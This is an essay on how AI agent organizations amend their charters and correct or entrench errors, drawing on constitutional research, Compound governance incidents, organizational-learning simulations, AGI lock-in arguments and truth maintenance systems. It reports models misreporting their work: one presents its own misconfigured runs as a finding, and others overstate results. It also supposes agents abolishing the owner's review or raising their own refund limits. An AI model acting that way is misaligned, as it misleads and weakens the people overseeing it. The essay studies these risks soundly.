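A stricter amendment rule should at least mean fewer amendments. *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (Lutz, 1994) examined all amendments to the constitutions of the 50 US states since 1776 and compared the patterns with data from 32 countries. An equation based on a constitution's length and the difficulty of amending it predicted the rate of amendment fairly well. But when the political scientist Astrid Lorenz later tried to apply Lutz's index of difficulty to other countries, it didn't work.

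In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2015) studied up to 790 past and present constitutions and found that the formal amendment rule had no significant effect on how often constitutions were amended. The estimated effect often didn't point in the expected direction. A better predictor was what they call amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable. They had no surveys of those attitudes, so they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution, and gave first constitutions a value of zero.

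This stand-in for culture is the weakest part of their case. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, agree that culture matters but argue that a count of amendments can't measure it. Countries also tend to keep their amendment rule when they replace their constitution, so the amendment rate under the previous constitution may partly reflect that rule rather than culture. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, examined up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries and found that the previous rate was not a robust predictor of the current one. Using separate measures of national culture, they found more amendments in individualistic and long-term-oriented societies.

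The formal rule is hard to measure too. Ginsburg and Melton compared existing indexes of amendment difficulty and found that only three pairs had a correlation above 0.5, and one pair had a negative correlation. Tsebelis thinks this is because founders use high thresholds and extra bodies as substitutes for each other. Among countries where a single body decides, 89 percent require at least two-thirds of the votes, compared with 52 percent of countries where three bodies must agree. Bulgaria requires three-quarters of one chamber, while Australia requires simple majorities in three bodies, so Bulgaria would rank as more rigid on an index that counts only thresholds and less rigid on one that counts only bodies.

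Tsebelis's index adds up the voting thresholds of every elected body that must approve an amendment. One chamber with a simple majority scores 0.5. Greece scores 0.6 for one parliament and 0.5 for the next, for a total of 1.10. Germany scores 0.86, because parties have similar shares of seats in its two chambers and the index counts similar chambers as little more than one. Minor requirements, such as a second reading, add 0.01.

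Across 94 democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in this index went with a 0.335-standard-deviation decrease in how often a country amended its constitution. The result is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0003), and Tsebelis calls it a resounding "yes" to Ginsburg and Melton's question. But the index accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in amendment frequency between these countries (0.335² ≈ 0.11).

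Part of the remaining variation is expected, because a strict rule prevents amendments but a lenient one only permits them. If all nine agents already liked the five-month rule, they would keep it under any threshold. Tsebelis therefore predicted that the number of amendments would vary more among flexible constitutions than among rigid ones, and the data supported this. The evidence was stronger after country experts rated each amendment and Tsebelis excluded the trivial ones. For the important amendments, though, the index predicted how much countries varied better than it predicted the average number.

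Informal barriers to amendment can be just as effective as formal ones. Contiades and Fotiadou give the example of the United Kingdom, where an ordinary majority in parliament can change any constitutional rule but politicians show restraint. They also describe how Greece requires an election between two votes on an amendment to give voters a say, but Greeks vote for parties on other grounds and the amendment hardly comes up. An AI organization could have an informal barrier if its agents treat the charter as a fixed instruction and never think to propose a change. Making the amendment rule easier would then have no effect.

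### What happens when amendment fails

People who can't amend a constitution may change what it means in practice. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, Tsebelis describes political change as a series of increasingly difficult steps, from ordinary policy to amendment to replacement, each taken only if the one before is not enough. Courts can also change a constitution's meaning by reinterpreting the text. *Myth and Misdirection in Constitutional Amendment*, an article on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, argues that the US Supreme Court in effect amended the Constitution when it recognised a right to privacy and when it struck down limits on political spending by corporations. It also notes that courts cannot make some changes, such as abolishing the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the president.

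Agents could do the same with a charter. If an agent thinks five months is too short but can't get seven votes, it might start counting from the customer's first ride instead of the date of purchase. This helps customers whose chains break in the sixth month. But the charter's wording hasn't changed, so a new agent that reads it literally will bring the mistake back, and the owner, who also reads it, will underestimate how much the company has to set aside for replacements.

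Replacing a constitution is more drastic than amending it. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year of amendments, but only 0.53 between a constitution and its replacement. Replacement therefore changes a great deal that may not have needed changing. The US Constitution was itself a replacement, written by delegates who were supposed to revise the Articles of Confederation and who ignored the procedure for doing so.

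For an AI organization, replacement might mean the owner shuts down the agents and starts again with a new charter. That would remove the five-month rule along with whatever the agents had got right. A high threshold can therefore block a small correction and lead to a much larger, less careful one later.

### When code enforces the amendment rule

Blockchain-based organizations are the closest existing case to a group of agents whose charter is built into its software, because a program runs its rules as written, whereas a country's officials can bend or ignore them. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, and programs on it can hold and pay out money without an operator. One such program, Compound, lends cryptocurrency and rewards its users with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the program.

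On 29 September 2021, an update to the Compound protocol took effect after passing with 729,781 votes in favour and none against. It was meant to set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers and to fix an older bug, but it let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch off the payouts and that any change required a seven-day process, as The Block reported in *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. The delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*.

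Within hours, a member proposed turning off the rewards temporarily. Voters backed the proposal, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have caused transactions to fail at other businesses whose software collected COMP. A second repair avoided this problem, passed without opposition and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug appeared. The mandatory process accounts for most of the wait, but the cancellation shows that even an emergency stop can be obstructed when other businesses depend on the system.

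Press reports disagreed about the size of the mistake. Leshner first said that at most 280,000 COMP, about $80 million, was at risk. Morris (2021), in *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users*, put the payout above $90 million. But according to Tally, a service for following such votes, a reserve kept refilling the faulty program. Four days after the bug appeared, another 202,472.5 COMP had become available, and BNN Bloomberg reported the new total in *DeFi platform's mistaken token giveaway climbs to $160 million*. The organization's newsletter, *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), later accounted for the tokens. The table values them at $316 each, the price on 4 October.

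| What happened to the COMP | Tokens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users claimed it and returned it | 163,000 | $52 million |
| Users claimed it and had not returned it by 14 October | About 200,000 | $63 million |
| Nobody claimed it | 130,000 | $41 million |
| Total at risk | About 493,000 | $156 million |

The $160 million was therefore the amount at risk. Users wrongly claimed about $115 million and kept about $63 million of it. Leshner had asked them to return the tokens and threatened those who refused, so the recovery depended on persuasion rather than on the program.

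The 202,472.5 COMP that arrived on the fourth day would have been safe if somebody could have stopped the payouts on the first. A waiting period helps only if someone uses it to find the problem. Here the faulty update had gone through the same process, and several members had checked it, but nobody caught the mistake.

### What a delay protects

Three years later, a delay helped Compound. In July 2024, a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large COMP holder known as Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 COMP into an investment scheme it controlled. Voters had rejected two earlier versions that asked for 92,000. According to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024), the group bought enough tokens on the open market to help the new version pass narrowly on 28 July. The 499,000 COMP was worth about $24 million, and by some estimates it would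 have given Humpy enough votes to influence later decisions.

Bankless reported that the program was not due to transfer the tokens until 30 July. In the meantime, the group agreed to withdraw the proposal in return for a new product that would pay COMP holders, according to Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product*. Tally's voting record lists the proposal as cancelled. The delay gave the other members time to bargain before the tokens were transferred, and some of them responded by proposing a longer delay.

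Both cases call for different rules for stopping a system and changing it. A mistaken emergency stop loses a few days of rewards and breaks some transactions, while a wrongful transfer may be permanent. Compound could have let a few people pause payouts immediately and kept the seven-day delay for everything else, but blockchain organizations try to avoid having to trust particular people. The bicycle-parts company has less reason to object, because it already has an owner.

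### Who may amend the rules of AI agents

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, and it uses the document to train them. Anthropic expects to revise the constitution as its understanding improves, and accepts that parts of it may look mistaken in hindsight. It asks Claude models for their views on the text but decides on revisions itself. The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Claude is supposed to respect these even when it can't refute an argument for an exception.

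National constitutions mostly bind the same institutions that can amend them. Claude's constitution governs models that can't amend it, though Anthropic can. In it, Anthropic asks the models to prioritize not undermining human oversight for now, because training may have given them flawed values or beliefs without anyone noticing. If the models could vote on amendments, one with a flawed value might well vote to keep that value.

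Anthropic's constitution is easy to correct in one respect, because only Anthropic has to agree to a change. But Anthropic has to notice a mistake first, and every copy of a model trained on the document may share that mistake. New wording also changes a model's dispositions only after further training.

Agents that amend their own rules face a different problem, which is that they may add too many. In Andy Hall's experiment, where agents wrote their own constitution, nothing seems to have stopped them from adding clause after clause. Each clause an agent reads takes up context, and each new clause may conflict with the old ones. A longer text isn't necessarily worse, though, and Elkins and colleagues found that long national constitutions lasted slightly longer than short ones.

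Tests of agent memory give a better idea of how much the permitted kinds of change can matter. In experiments by Song and colleagues, an agent did better when it could delete old lessons, but did worse than with no memory at all when it could rewrite and merge them freely. The experiments tested one agent's lessons about websites, so the results may not apply to a group amending its charter. Still, the most flexible procedure did the most damage, even though no dispute over power was involved.

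Researchers could isolate the effect of an amendment rule by giving several groups of agents the same charter with the same planted mistake and varying only the number of votes needed to amend the charter. They would have to measure both how soon each group repaired the mistake and how many good rules it damaged. They could also test groups that mix several models to see whether a supermajority protects good rules better when the voters differ.

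### Rules to keep out of the agents' reach

An organization can recover from most bad rules if it keeps the means of finding and changing them. This is the best argument for putting a few rules beyond the agents' reach. Suppose five of the nine agents vote to require unanimity for all future amendments. Those five then can't undo their decision by themselves, and no replacement period between 4 and 12 months can be changed. The charter could prevent this by requiring any increase in the threshold to pass under the new threshold.

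The owner's quarterly review of the accounts needs similar protection because it is the company's main external check. Without it, the agents could go on losing money under a mistaken rule with nobody outside the group to tell them. An agent could make a reasonable case for abolishing the review, since preparing the accounts takes time and the owner seldom objects to anything. The original customer records also need protection from deletion, because a later agent would need them to reconsider format A.

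Agents can also quickly come to favour whatever earned them good ratings, as with the unrequested refunds in Shao and colleagues' experiment. If such agents could raise the refund limit themselves, they could do so many times between one set of accounts and the next.

A protected rule can also be wrong, and the agents who work with it may be the first to see the problem. If they have no legitimate way to change it, they may reinterpret it or work around it. Agents who can't change a rule themselves could still propose a change and give their evidence, and the owner could decide. The protected list should also be short. It should include the accounts, the original records and the amendment rule itself, because losing them would make other mistakes harder to correct. The five-month promise can be left off, because the agents can safely get it wrong and try again.

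Writing "agents may not change this" in a charter isn't enough to enforce it, since an agent may never read the line or may find a reason to make an exception. The company could store the protected rules where agents can read but not edit them, and have software block actions that break them. The company would then need someone who can pause that software quickly. An owner who checks in only once a quarter would take longer than Compound's seven days.

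## Whether AI organizations keep errors longer than human ones

Human companies also run for years on bad file formats and outdated rules, so an AI organization that does the same isn't necessarily worse. An error's duration can be measured in time or in the number of decisions it affects, and the number of decisions matters more to the customers who get wrong answers. Suppose a human-run company makes 20 decisions a week under a mistaken rule and corrects the rule after two years. The mistake affects 2,080 decisions. If AI agents make 2,000 such decisions a week and correct the rule after three weeks, the mistake lasts about a thirty-fifth as long but affects 6,000 decisions.

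Simulations of human organizations suggest which features of an organization make its errors last. Each simulated member is a few lines of code, so the results are not direct evidence about people or AI agents. They apply to either only where the simulation's assumptions fit.

### When everyone learns the handbook too quickly

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization whose members learn from a shared code of beliefs while the code learns from them. The code works much like a company handbook. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members starts with a random belief about every fact (1, −1 or no opinion), and the handbook starts empty. Two things then happen in every period:

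- Where the handbook contradicts a member's belief, the member adopts the handbook's view with probability p₁.
- Handbook entries move towards the majority view among members who are right about more facts than the handbook. If k more of these members disagree with an entry than agree with it, the entry changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k.

For example, with p₂ = 0.5 and k = 3, an entry changes 87.5 percent of the time. Nobody in the simulation checks facts. Reality has an influence only because the handbook is updated from the beliefs of the better-informed members, and these updates copy their false beliefs along with their true ones.

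Eventually every member's beliefs match the handbook, rightly or wrongly, and nothing changes after that. When members learn quickly from the handbook, they reach agreement sooner but end up knowing less, because the handbook can be improved only by drawing on people who disagree with it, and fast learners soon stop disagreeing. If an entry stays the same, a member who disagrees with it takes ten periods on average to adopt it when p₁ = 0.1, and 1.1 periods when p₁ = 0.9. March found that knowledge ended up highest when the handbook was updated quickly and the members learned slowly.

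A group that mixed fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit before the group reached agreement, so no member had a personal reason to learn slowly. The owner of an AI organization can avoid this problem by withholding the handbook from some agents.

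By default, though, an AI organization is close to March's worst case. An agent with the handbook in its prompt behaves as if p₁ were nearly 1. Agents that share a model also start with similar beliefs rather than random ones. If all 50 members of the simulation started with identical beliefs, the handbook would end up right about exactly the facts that any one of them knew at the start. Copies of a language model vary somewhat in what they write, so a real group would do better than that, but probably not 50 times better.

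### Why a fresh copy is not a new recruit

March then let members leave at random and replaced them with recruits who had random beliefs. Recruits knew less than the people they replaced, so the members' average knowledge fell. But where members learned quickly from the handbook, moderate turnover made the handbook more accurate, because a recruit was occasionally right about something that was wrong in the handbook.

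Turnover matters even more when the world changes. In another version, each fact had a 2 percent chance of reversing in every period. Once everybody agrees, the handbook stays the same while the facts move on, and an entry that was right at first is still right after t periods with probability

½(1 + 0.96^t).

That is 75 percent after 17 periods and 56 percent after 50, little better than chance. When a tenth of the members left each period, the handbook stayed moderately accurate. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends March's simulation, also found that a little turnover helps and offsets some of the harm from learning the handbook too fast.

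Agents don't retire, but their owner can replace them at any time. Replacing an agent with a fresh copy of the same model, however, provides little of the benefit of turnover. March stresses that turnover helps because recruits are diverse, not because of what they know, and that recruits who already resemble the handbook are much less useful. A fresh copy has the same tendencies as the agent it replaces, and it reads the handbook right away. An agent based on a different model would be closer to March's recruit, especially if it worked for a while before reading the handbook.

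### Getting good at the wrong thing

An organization can also stay with a worse method because it has become good at using that method. Organization theorists call this a competency trap. March traces it to increasing returns, in which practicing an activity improves its results, which leads to more practice.

Suppose the bicycle-parts company judges warranty claims by reading customers' emails. It could settle 60 claims a day at full skill, but it is at 90 percent, so it settles 54. If it asked for photographs of the broken part instead, it could eventually settle 100 a day, but it would start at 40 percent skill and settle only 40. If each day of practice added 5 percentage points, the company would settle 14 fewer claims than usual on the first day, 9 fewer on the second and 4 fewer on the third. It would settle more than usual from the fourth day and make up the loss by the end of the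 seventh.

A company experienced with emails never switches if it picks whichever method works better today. A company with only 60 percent skill at emails would settle 36 claims a day, so it would switch at once and soon overtake its more experienced rival. March explains that organizations explore too little because the rewards of trying something new are less certain, come later, and often go to a different part of the organization from the one that makes the effort.

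AI agents have an advantage here. Unless developers retrain the model, whatever an agent has learned about reading claims is in its notes and scripts. The company can give the photographs to agents that have never seen those notes, let them practise for a week and compare the results. A human company can't make its email experts forget what they know, and may find it hard to tell them that their skill is no longer needed. But somebody at the bicycle-parts company still has to decide that the trial is worth a week of worse results, and an agent whose task is to clear today's claims has no reason to propose it.

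### Whether managers can stop it

A human company has managers who can order people to change. Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau (2019), in *Can hierarchy hold back the dynamics of self-reinforcing processes?*, simulated 1,000 employees who choose again and again between two working rules, A and B. For example, A might mean handling jobs in order of arrival and B handling the urgent ones first. Let x be the share of employees using A minus the share using B. Without managers, an employee picks A if

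E_A·e^(1.5cx) > E_B·e^(−1.5cx).

E_A and E_B are random numbers between 0 and 1 that represent chance circumstances, and c, also between 0 and 1, sets the benefit of using the same rule as everyone else.

The result without managers can be worked out by hand. When A is ahead, an employee picks it with probability 1 − ½e^(−3cx), so the balance stays where it is, on average, if

x = 1 − e^(−3cx).

An even split (x = 0) always satisfies this equation. Another solution exists only if c is above one third. At c = 0.5, that solution is x = 0.58, so 79 percent of employees use the leading rule. At c = 1, it is x = 0.94, or 97 percent. The simulated averages match these values. An early lead grows if fitting in is worth more than the one-third threshold, and which rule gets that lead is random. Otherwise, the lead fades.

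Petermann and colleagues then gave employees managers. With c = 1, each employee gained a bonus L for using the same rule as their manager and lost L for using the other one. The researchers counted a company as locked in if more than 95 percent of employees used one rule for at least 500 rounds. This happened within 6,000 rounds in at least 98 percent of runs, however strong the managers were and however many people reported to each. Strong managers mostly delayed it:

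| Employees per manager | Average rounds before lock-in, weak managers (L = 0.5) | Average rounds before lock-in, strong managers (L = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 480 | 2,058 |
| 3 | 498 | 1,407 |
| 5 | 482 | 1,003 |
| 10 | 431 | 654 |

Weak managers brought lock-in forward compared with having no managers at all.

The researchers conclude that self-reinforcement usually beats hierarchy, but the managers in their simulation choose between the two rules in the same way as everyone else. Neither rule is better, so nobody in the company has a better rule to hold out for. At L = 5, an employee can never gain by disobeying, because fitting in with the crowd is worth at most e^1.5, or about 4.5. The company locks in anyway, because its managers are part of the crowd. Obedience alone therefore doesn't prevent lock-in, but the simulation doesn't test what happens when a manager has noticed a mistake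 and wants to correct it.

Petermann and colleagues came closer to that question by changing the managers' influence, L, partway through a run, with c = 0.5. Raising L from 0.1 to 1 strengthened the rule that was already ahead. Raising it to 3 made the company swing back and forth before it tipped towards the other rule. Lowering L from 3 to 0.1 locked in whichever rule was ahead at that moment. A weak reform can therefore entrench the practice it was meant to replace, and a strong one has to end while the new practice is ahead.

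The researchers also cite a real case, the Bertelsmann Book Club, whose business model stopped working as the market for printed media changed. The owners replaced its top management six times between 1990 and 2007. Each new team made changes, but none got the club out of its old way of doing business. One failed company doesn't show how often this happens, and the club may have had no good alternative.

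An AI organization's owner has more direct authority than any of these managers. A line added to every agent's prompt reaches the whole company in seconds, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that agents would follow it. The agents also have no habits formed over twenty years to give up. The owner of the bicycle-parts company could end the use of format A in new scripts within a day, but it doesn't know that format A is a problem.

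### The case for each side

The best argument that AI organizations keep errors longer is that they can lack the disagreement that arises in human companies without planning, as people retire, quarrel, bring habits from competitors, and complain about the software. Ten agents running on one model can all miss the same mistake, and an eleventh copy assigned to review their work may miss it too. Agents also work quickly. If they do in a day what human staff would do in a month, an owner who reviews the accounts every 90 days has to check the equivalent of seven and a half years of human work each time.

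Competition may also correct fewer errors among AI organizations than among human ones. When a human company keeps a bad practice, a rival with a better one can take its customers. But AI organizations that use the same model may have all made the same mistake.

March's paper includes a second model that helps show how much this lost variety could matter. Say 100 companies compete and only the best performer wins. If their results all come from the same bell curve, each has a 1 percent chance. Now suppose one company's average result rises by half a standard deviation and its results vary half as much. Against a single rival, it wins 67 percent of the time. Against all 99, its chance of winning falls to about 0.06 percent, because it almost never has an exceptional result. Copying one reliable method everywhere therefore helps a company avoid being the worst, but makes it less likely to discover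 something much better.

The best argument for AI organizations is that they can test and reverse early decisions in ways no human company can. The bicycle-parts company could keep a copy of its files from the first week, start ten new versions from that point and count how many choose format A. If each choice were a coin toss, all ten would choose A only about once in a thousand tries. If all ten did choose A, that would mean the agents lean towards A and that starting again with the same model wouldn't help. The company could also try format B on a working copy of itself while the original continued to serve customers. If B turned out better, it could replace its whole staff overnight with agents that had already used B, without paying for retraining or redundancy.

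Agents also have no salary or rank to protect, and they don't remember making a choice once their context is cleared. This should make them more willing to admit mistakes than a manager who chose format A and may defend it for years to avoid losing face or a promotion. I expect this to help some companies a great deal.

Replacing the decision-makers removes only one obstacle to reversing an early decision. The Bertelsmann Book Club stayed trapped even under new executives who hadn't made the original choices and had strong career reasons to reverse them. Resetting an AI organization erases good lessons along with bad ones, and it leaves in place the customers, suppliers and contracts that depend on the old decision.

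AI organizations seem better than human ones at correcting mistakes once someone has identified them, but worse at identifying them. How much worse depends on how well agents judge their own work.

### How models judge their own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks from its staff's work and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

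A mistake like this could easily enter an organization's memory as a fact. An agent at the bicycle-parts company might send customers a survey with a broken link, get no replies, and record that customers don't answer surveys. Later agents would have a reason not to send another survey, so the company would never collect the evidence that could correct the record.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. In October, Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. Deciding whether an old rule still makes sense is an open-ended task, so agents may be weakest at the kind of review that would find mistaken rules.

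Agents can also overstate what they have achieved. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers its title question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An owner who reads only the agents' reports would have little reason to look for a better method.

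People are biased judges too. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled theirs, and valued an idea's chance of being true over its novelty. But because scientists' preferences differ, they can correct each other to some extent, while copies of a model may all share the same preference.

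The study found that models without trained reasoning produced a narrow range of similar ideas, while reasoning models ranged more widely. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, which states that something makes no difference, whereas people do so more readily. This could matter a good deal for error correction, because many bad rules achieve nothing but do no obvious damage, and an organization finds them only if somebody suggests that they might not work. Asking the models to adopt a scientist's persona or giving them extra documents helped only slightly. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the experts, so adding an AI reviewer would not reliably solve the problem.

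Larger groups don't necessarily remove these limits. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes a study of 900 agents in 35 simulated laboratories. The agents' research was rigorous but less novel than human work, and they still needed human guidance. In March's terms, they were better at exploiting what was known than at exploring.

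None of these studies measured how long an error lasts. A direct test would give teams of people and teams of agents the same business with the same planted mistake, then record how many days each team took to correct it and how many decisions it affected in the meantime. The test would also have to vary whether the mistake was visible in the results, since agents might well correct visible mistakes faster than people but hidden ones more slowly.

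### From years to millennia

Some researchers think AI could preserve institutions far longer than any human organization has lasted. The best-known argument comes from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

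Suppose that one country, company or alliance dominates the world after the arrival of AGI and wants a constitution to last forever. It could proceed as follows:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives this AGI control of the police and the military, or builds their AI systems and robots to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
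4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what they meant by the US Constitution. Two countries could also use AGIs to enforce a permanent treaty, if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

MacAskill adds other ways in which early choices could last. A digital mind doesn't age, so a digital ruler could stay in power indefinitely. People may also be able to design their successors, including what those successors want. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances because older generations die and newer ones replace them, and MacAskill suggests that the same may be true of moral progress. If each generation designs the next to share its views, this source of change disappears. The turnover March described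 would then stop helping too, because it relies on recruits who don't already share the organization's beliefs.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the world locked in when its long-run outcome was notably uncertain and then became much less so. MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests that nobody can leave, whereas in many of these scenarios the people in power could change course but never want to. The cost-based definition of lock-in also covers this case, since rulers who like the existing order would give up nothing to leave it.

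Elkins and colleagues found that half of national constitutions last no more than nineteen years, which corresponds to a 3.6 percent chance of ending in any given year. For a constitution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, that annual chance would have to be about 0.00007 percent, some 50,000 times lower.

Storing copies of an AGI protects it well against independent accidents, but not against a flaw that every copy shares. If the AGI has five copies in separate places, each with a 1 percent chance of destruction in a year, and somebody replaces lost copies annually, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion. If a shared flaw had a one in a thousand chance of bringing the system down each year, the system would have an even chance of failing within about 700 years, however many copies there were.

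### Objections to very long lock-in

One objection to lock-in is that empires, religions and laws have changed constantly, so the effects of today's choices may fade too. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Past rulers died, couldn't control what their successors believed, and faced rivals and new inventions, and advanced AI might remove each of these causes of change. His reply explains how change could stop, but doesn't show whether it will.

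The plan also requires developers to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend. Anthropic accepts that training may have given its Claude models flawed values that nobody has noticed. A developer who can't rule this out can't be sure what an AGI would preserve. Reloading the original AGI wouldn't solve the problem, because comparing later versions with it shows how they have drifted but not what was wrong with the original. A mistaken reading of the constitution could therefore last as long as the constitution does.

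The argument also depends on there being no strong rivals. MacAskill thinks a dominant power is reasonably likely in the decades after AGI, but he is not confident that any of these events will happen. He still expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, not a model's output.

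Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in as one of the weakest points in its author's own series of essays, which argues that this century could shape the far future. The author calls the original treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

The bicycle-parts company keeps format A only because replacing it takes more work than the company will pay for, and better tools or a new owner could change that at any time. By contrast, powerful people, or the AGIs they built, would deliberately preserve the million-year world government that MacAskill describes and would control every means of changing it. Experiments in which agents copy each other's code or song recommendations therefore provide little evidence about whether such a government could last.

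In both cases, copies can't see their own mistakes, but the company has a protection that a single world order would lack. If the company loses enough money on duplicate accounts and misdirected parcels, it will close, and its customers will buy their chains elsewhere.

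## Tracking what rests on a decision so that it can be withdrawn

After an agent shows that customers often change their email address, the bicycle-parts company still has to find everything it built on the opposite assumption. Searching the files for the word "email" would turn up thousands of harmless lines and miss decisions that depend on the assumption without mentioning email. The job would be much easier if each record listed what it depends on. Computer scientists worked out how to use such lists long before language models existed.

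### How a truth maintenance system works

In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with its justifications. A justification is a set of other beliefs that together give enough reason to hold this one. A belief is "in" if it has at least one justification whose beliefs are all in, and "out" otherwise. Marking a belief out means that the system has no reason to hold it, not that the belief is false.

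The company's records might look like this:

| Record | Rests on | After the company withdraws record 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customers rarely change their email address | Assumed in week one | Out |
| 2. Every order includes an email address | The order form | In |
| 3. Customer records use format A | 1 and 2 together | Out |
| 4. Billing looks up customers by email address | 3 | Out |
| 5. An unknown address means a new customer | 3 | Out |
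| 6. Most of the marketing budget goes on finding new customers, since most buyers seem to be new | 5 | Out |
| 7. Checkout asks customers to type their address twice | 3, or separately 2 (receipts go to that address) | In |

The system handles the withdrawal in three steps:

1. It marks record 1 as out.
2. It follows the links forward and provisionally marks records 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 as out.
3. It goes back over those five and restores any that still has a complete justification. Record 7 has one that doesn't involve format A, so it comes back in.

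Marking everything out first prevents beliefs from justifying each other in a circle. Suppose the company built a tool to merge duplicate customers because a script uses email addresses, and later cited the tool as the reason to keep the script. A program that only checked whether each record still had a justification would keep both forever. Doyle's system restores neither, because neither has a justification that rests on anything outside the pair.

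A justification can also require that some other belief not be held. Record 1 could read "assume that customers rarely change their address unless a count shows otherwise". As soon as an agent stored such a count, the withdrawal would start, even if nobody remembered that format A depended on this assumption.

The system saves people the work of finding what depends on the decision, including the marketing budget, which few people would have connected with a file format. It doesn't choose format B or repair anything, and the billing script keeps running after its record is marked "out".

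### Keeping two plans at once

Doyle's system holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so comparing A with B means switching the whole set from one to the other and back. De Kleer (1986) removed this restriction in *An Assumption-based TMS* by labelling each piece of data with the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

Let E be the assumption that the company identifies customers by email address, N that it identifies them by number, and H that people who share an email address have separate accounts. "Billing looks up customers by email address" gets the label {E}. "Each person has their own order history" gets {N, H}. "Checkout asks for an email address" gets the empty set, because it holds under either plan. E and H contradict each other, so the system records {E, H} as a "nogood", a combination to avoid. To see whether a record belongs to a plan, an agent only has to check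 whether the plan includes every assumption in one of the record's sets.

Twenty yes-or-no assumptions allow more than a million combinations, so de Kleer's program stores conclusions and contradictions in their most general form. Once it finds that assumptions E and H contradict each other, it also rules out every larger set that contains both. In his example with three two-way choices, trying every combination takes 24 demanding calculations. An ordinary search that backs up after each contradiction takes 14, and recording what depends on what would avoid eight of those.

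De Kleer had needed something like this for troubleshooting electronic circuits, where each assumption is that one component works. If a prediction is wrong, at least one assumption behind it is false. Similarly, if a regular customer receives a welcome discount by mistake, the company could use the labels behind that result to see which assumptions might be false.

### Which belief to give up

A list of what might be wrong doesn't settle which item to drop. Belief revision is the study of how to choose, and its main theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes to legal codes, where repealing one law raises the question of which others must go with it.

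Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* sets out three kinds of change to a set of beliefs K, which includes everything that follows logically from its members. Expansion, K + p, adds a belief p and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it, so

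K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

Suppose the company believes that customers rarely change their address, and that if they rarely do, format A creates few duplicate accounts. An audit then finds many duplicates. If the company accepts the audit, it has to give up at least one of the two beliefs, and logic allows either. AGM theorists settle this with a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, which orders beliefs by how reluctantly one would give them up. If the belief about customers ranks lower, the agents give it up and reconsider format A. If it ranks higher, they keep it and look for a bug in the checkout page. When one belief implies another, the agents can't keep the first while giving up the second, so the second must rank at least as high.

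AGM leaves open who sets the ranking. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey, notes that the theory was designed for a single agent, and that groups also need ways to combine beliefs and decide whom to trust. The company would build lock-in into its reasoning if it took the obvious shortcut of disturbing as few records as possible. Giving up the assumption in record 1 withdraws five decisions, at least provisionally, while blaming the checkout page withdraws none. The shortcut would therefore favor keeping the assumption even if it were mistaken, and more strongly the more the agents had built on it.

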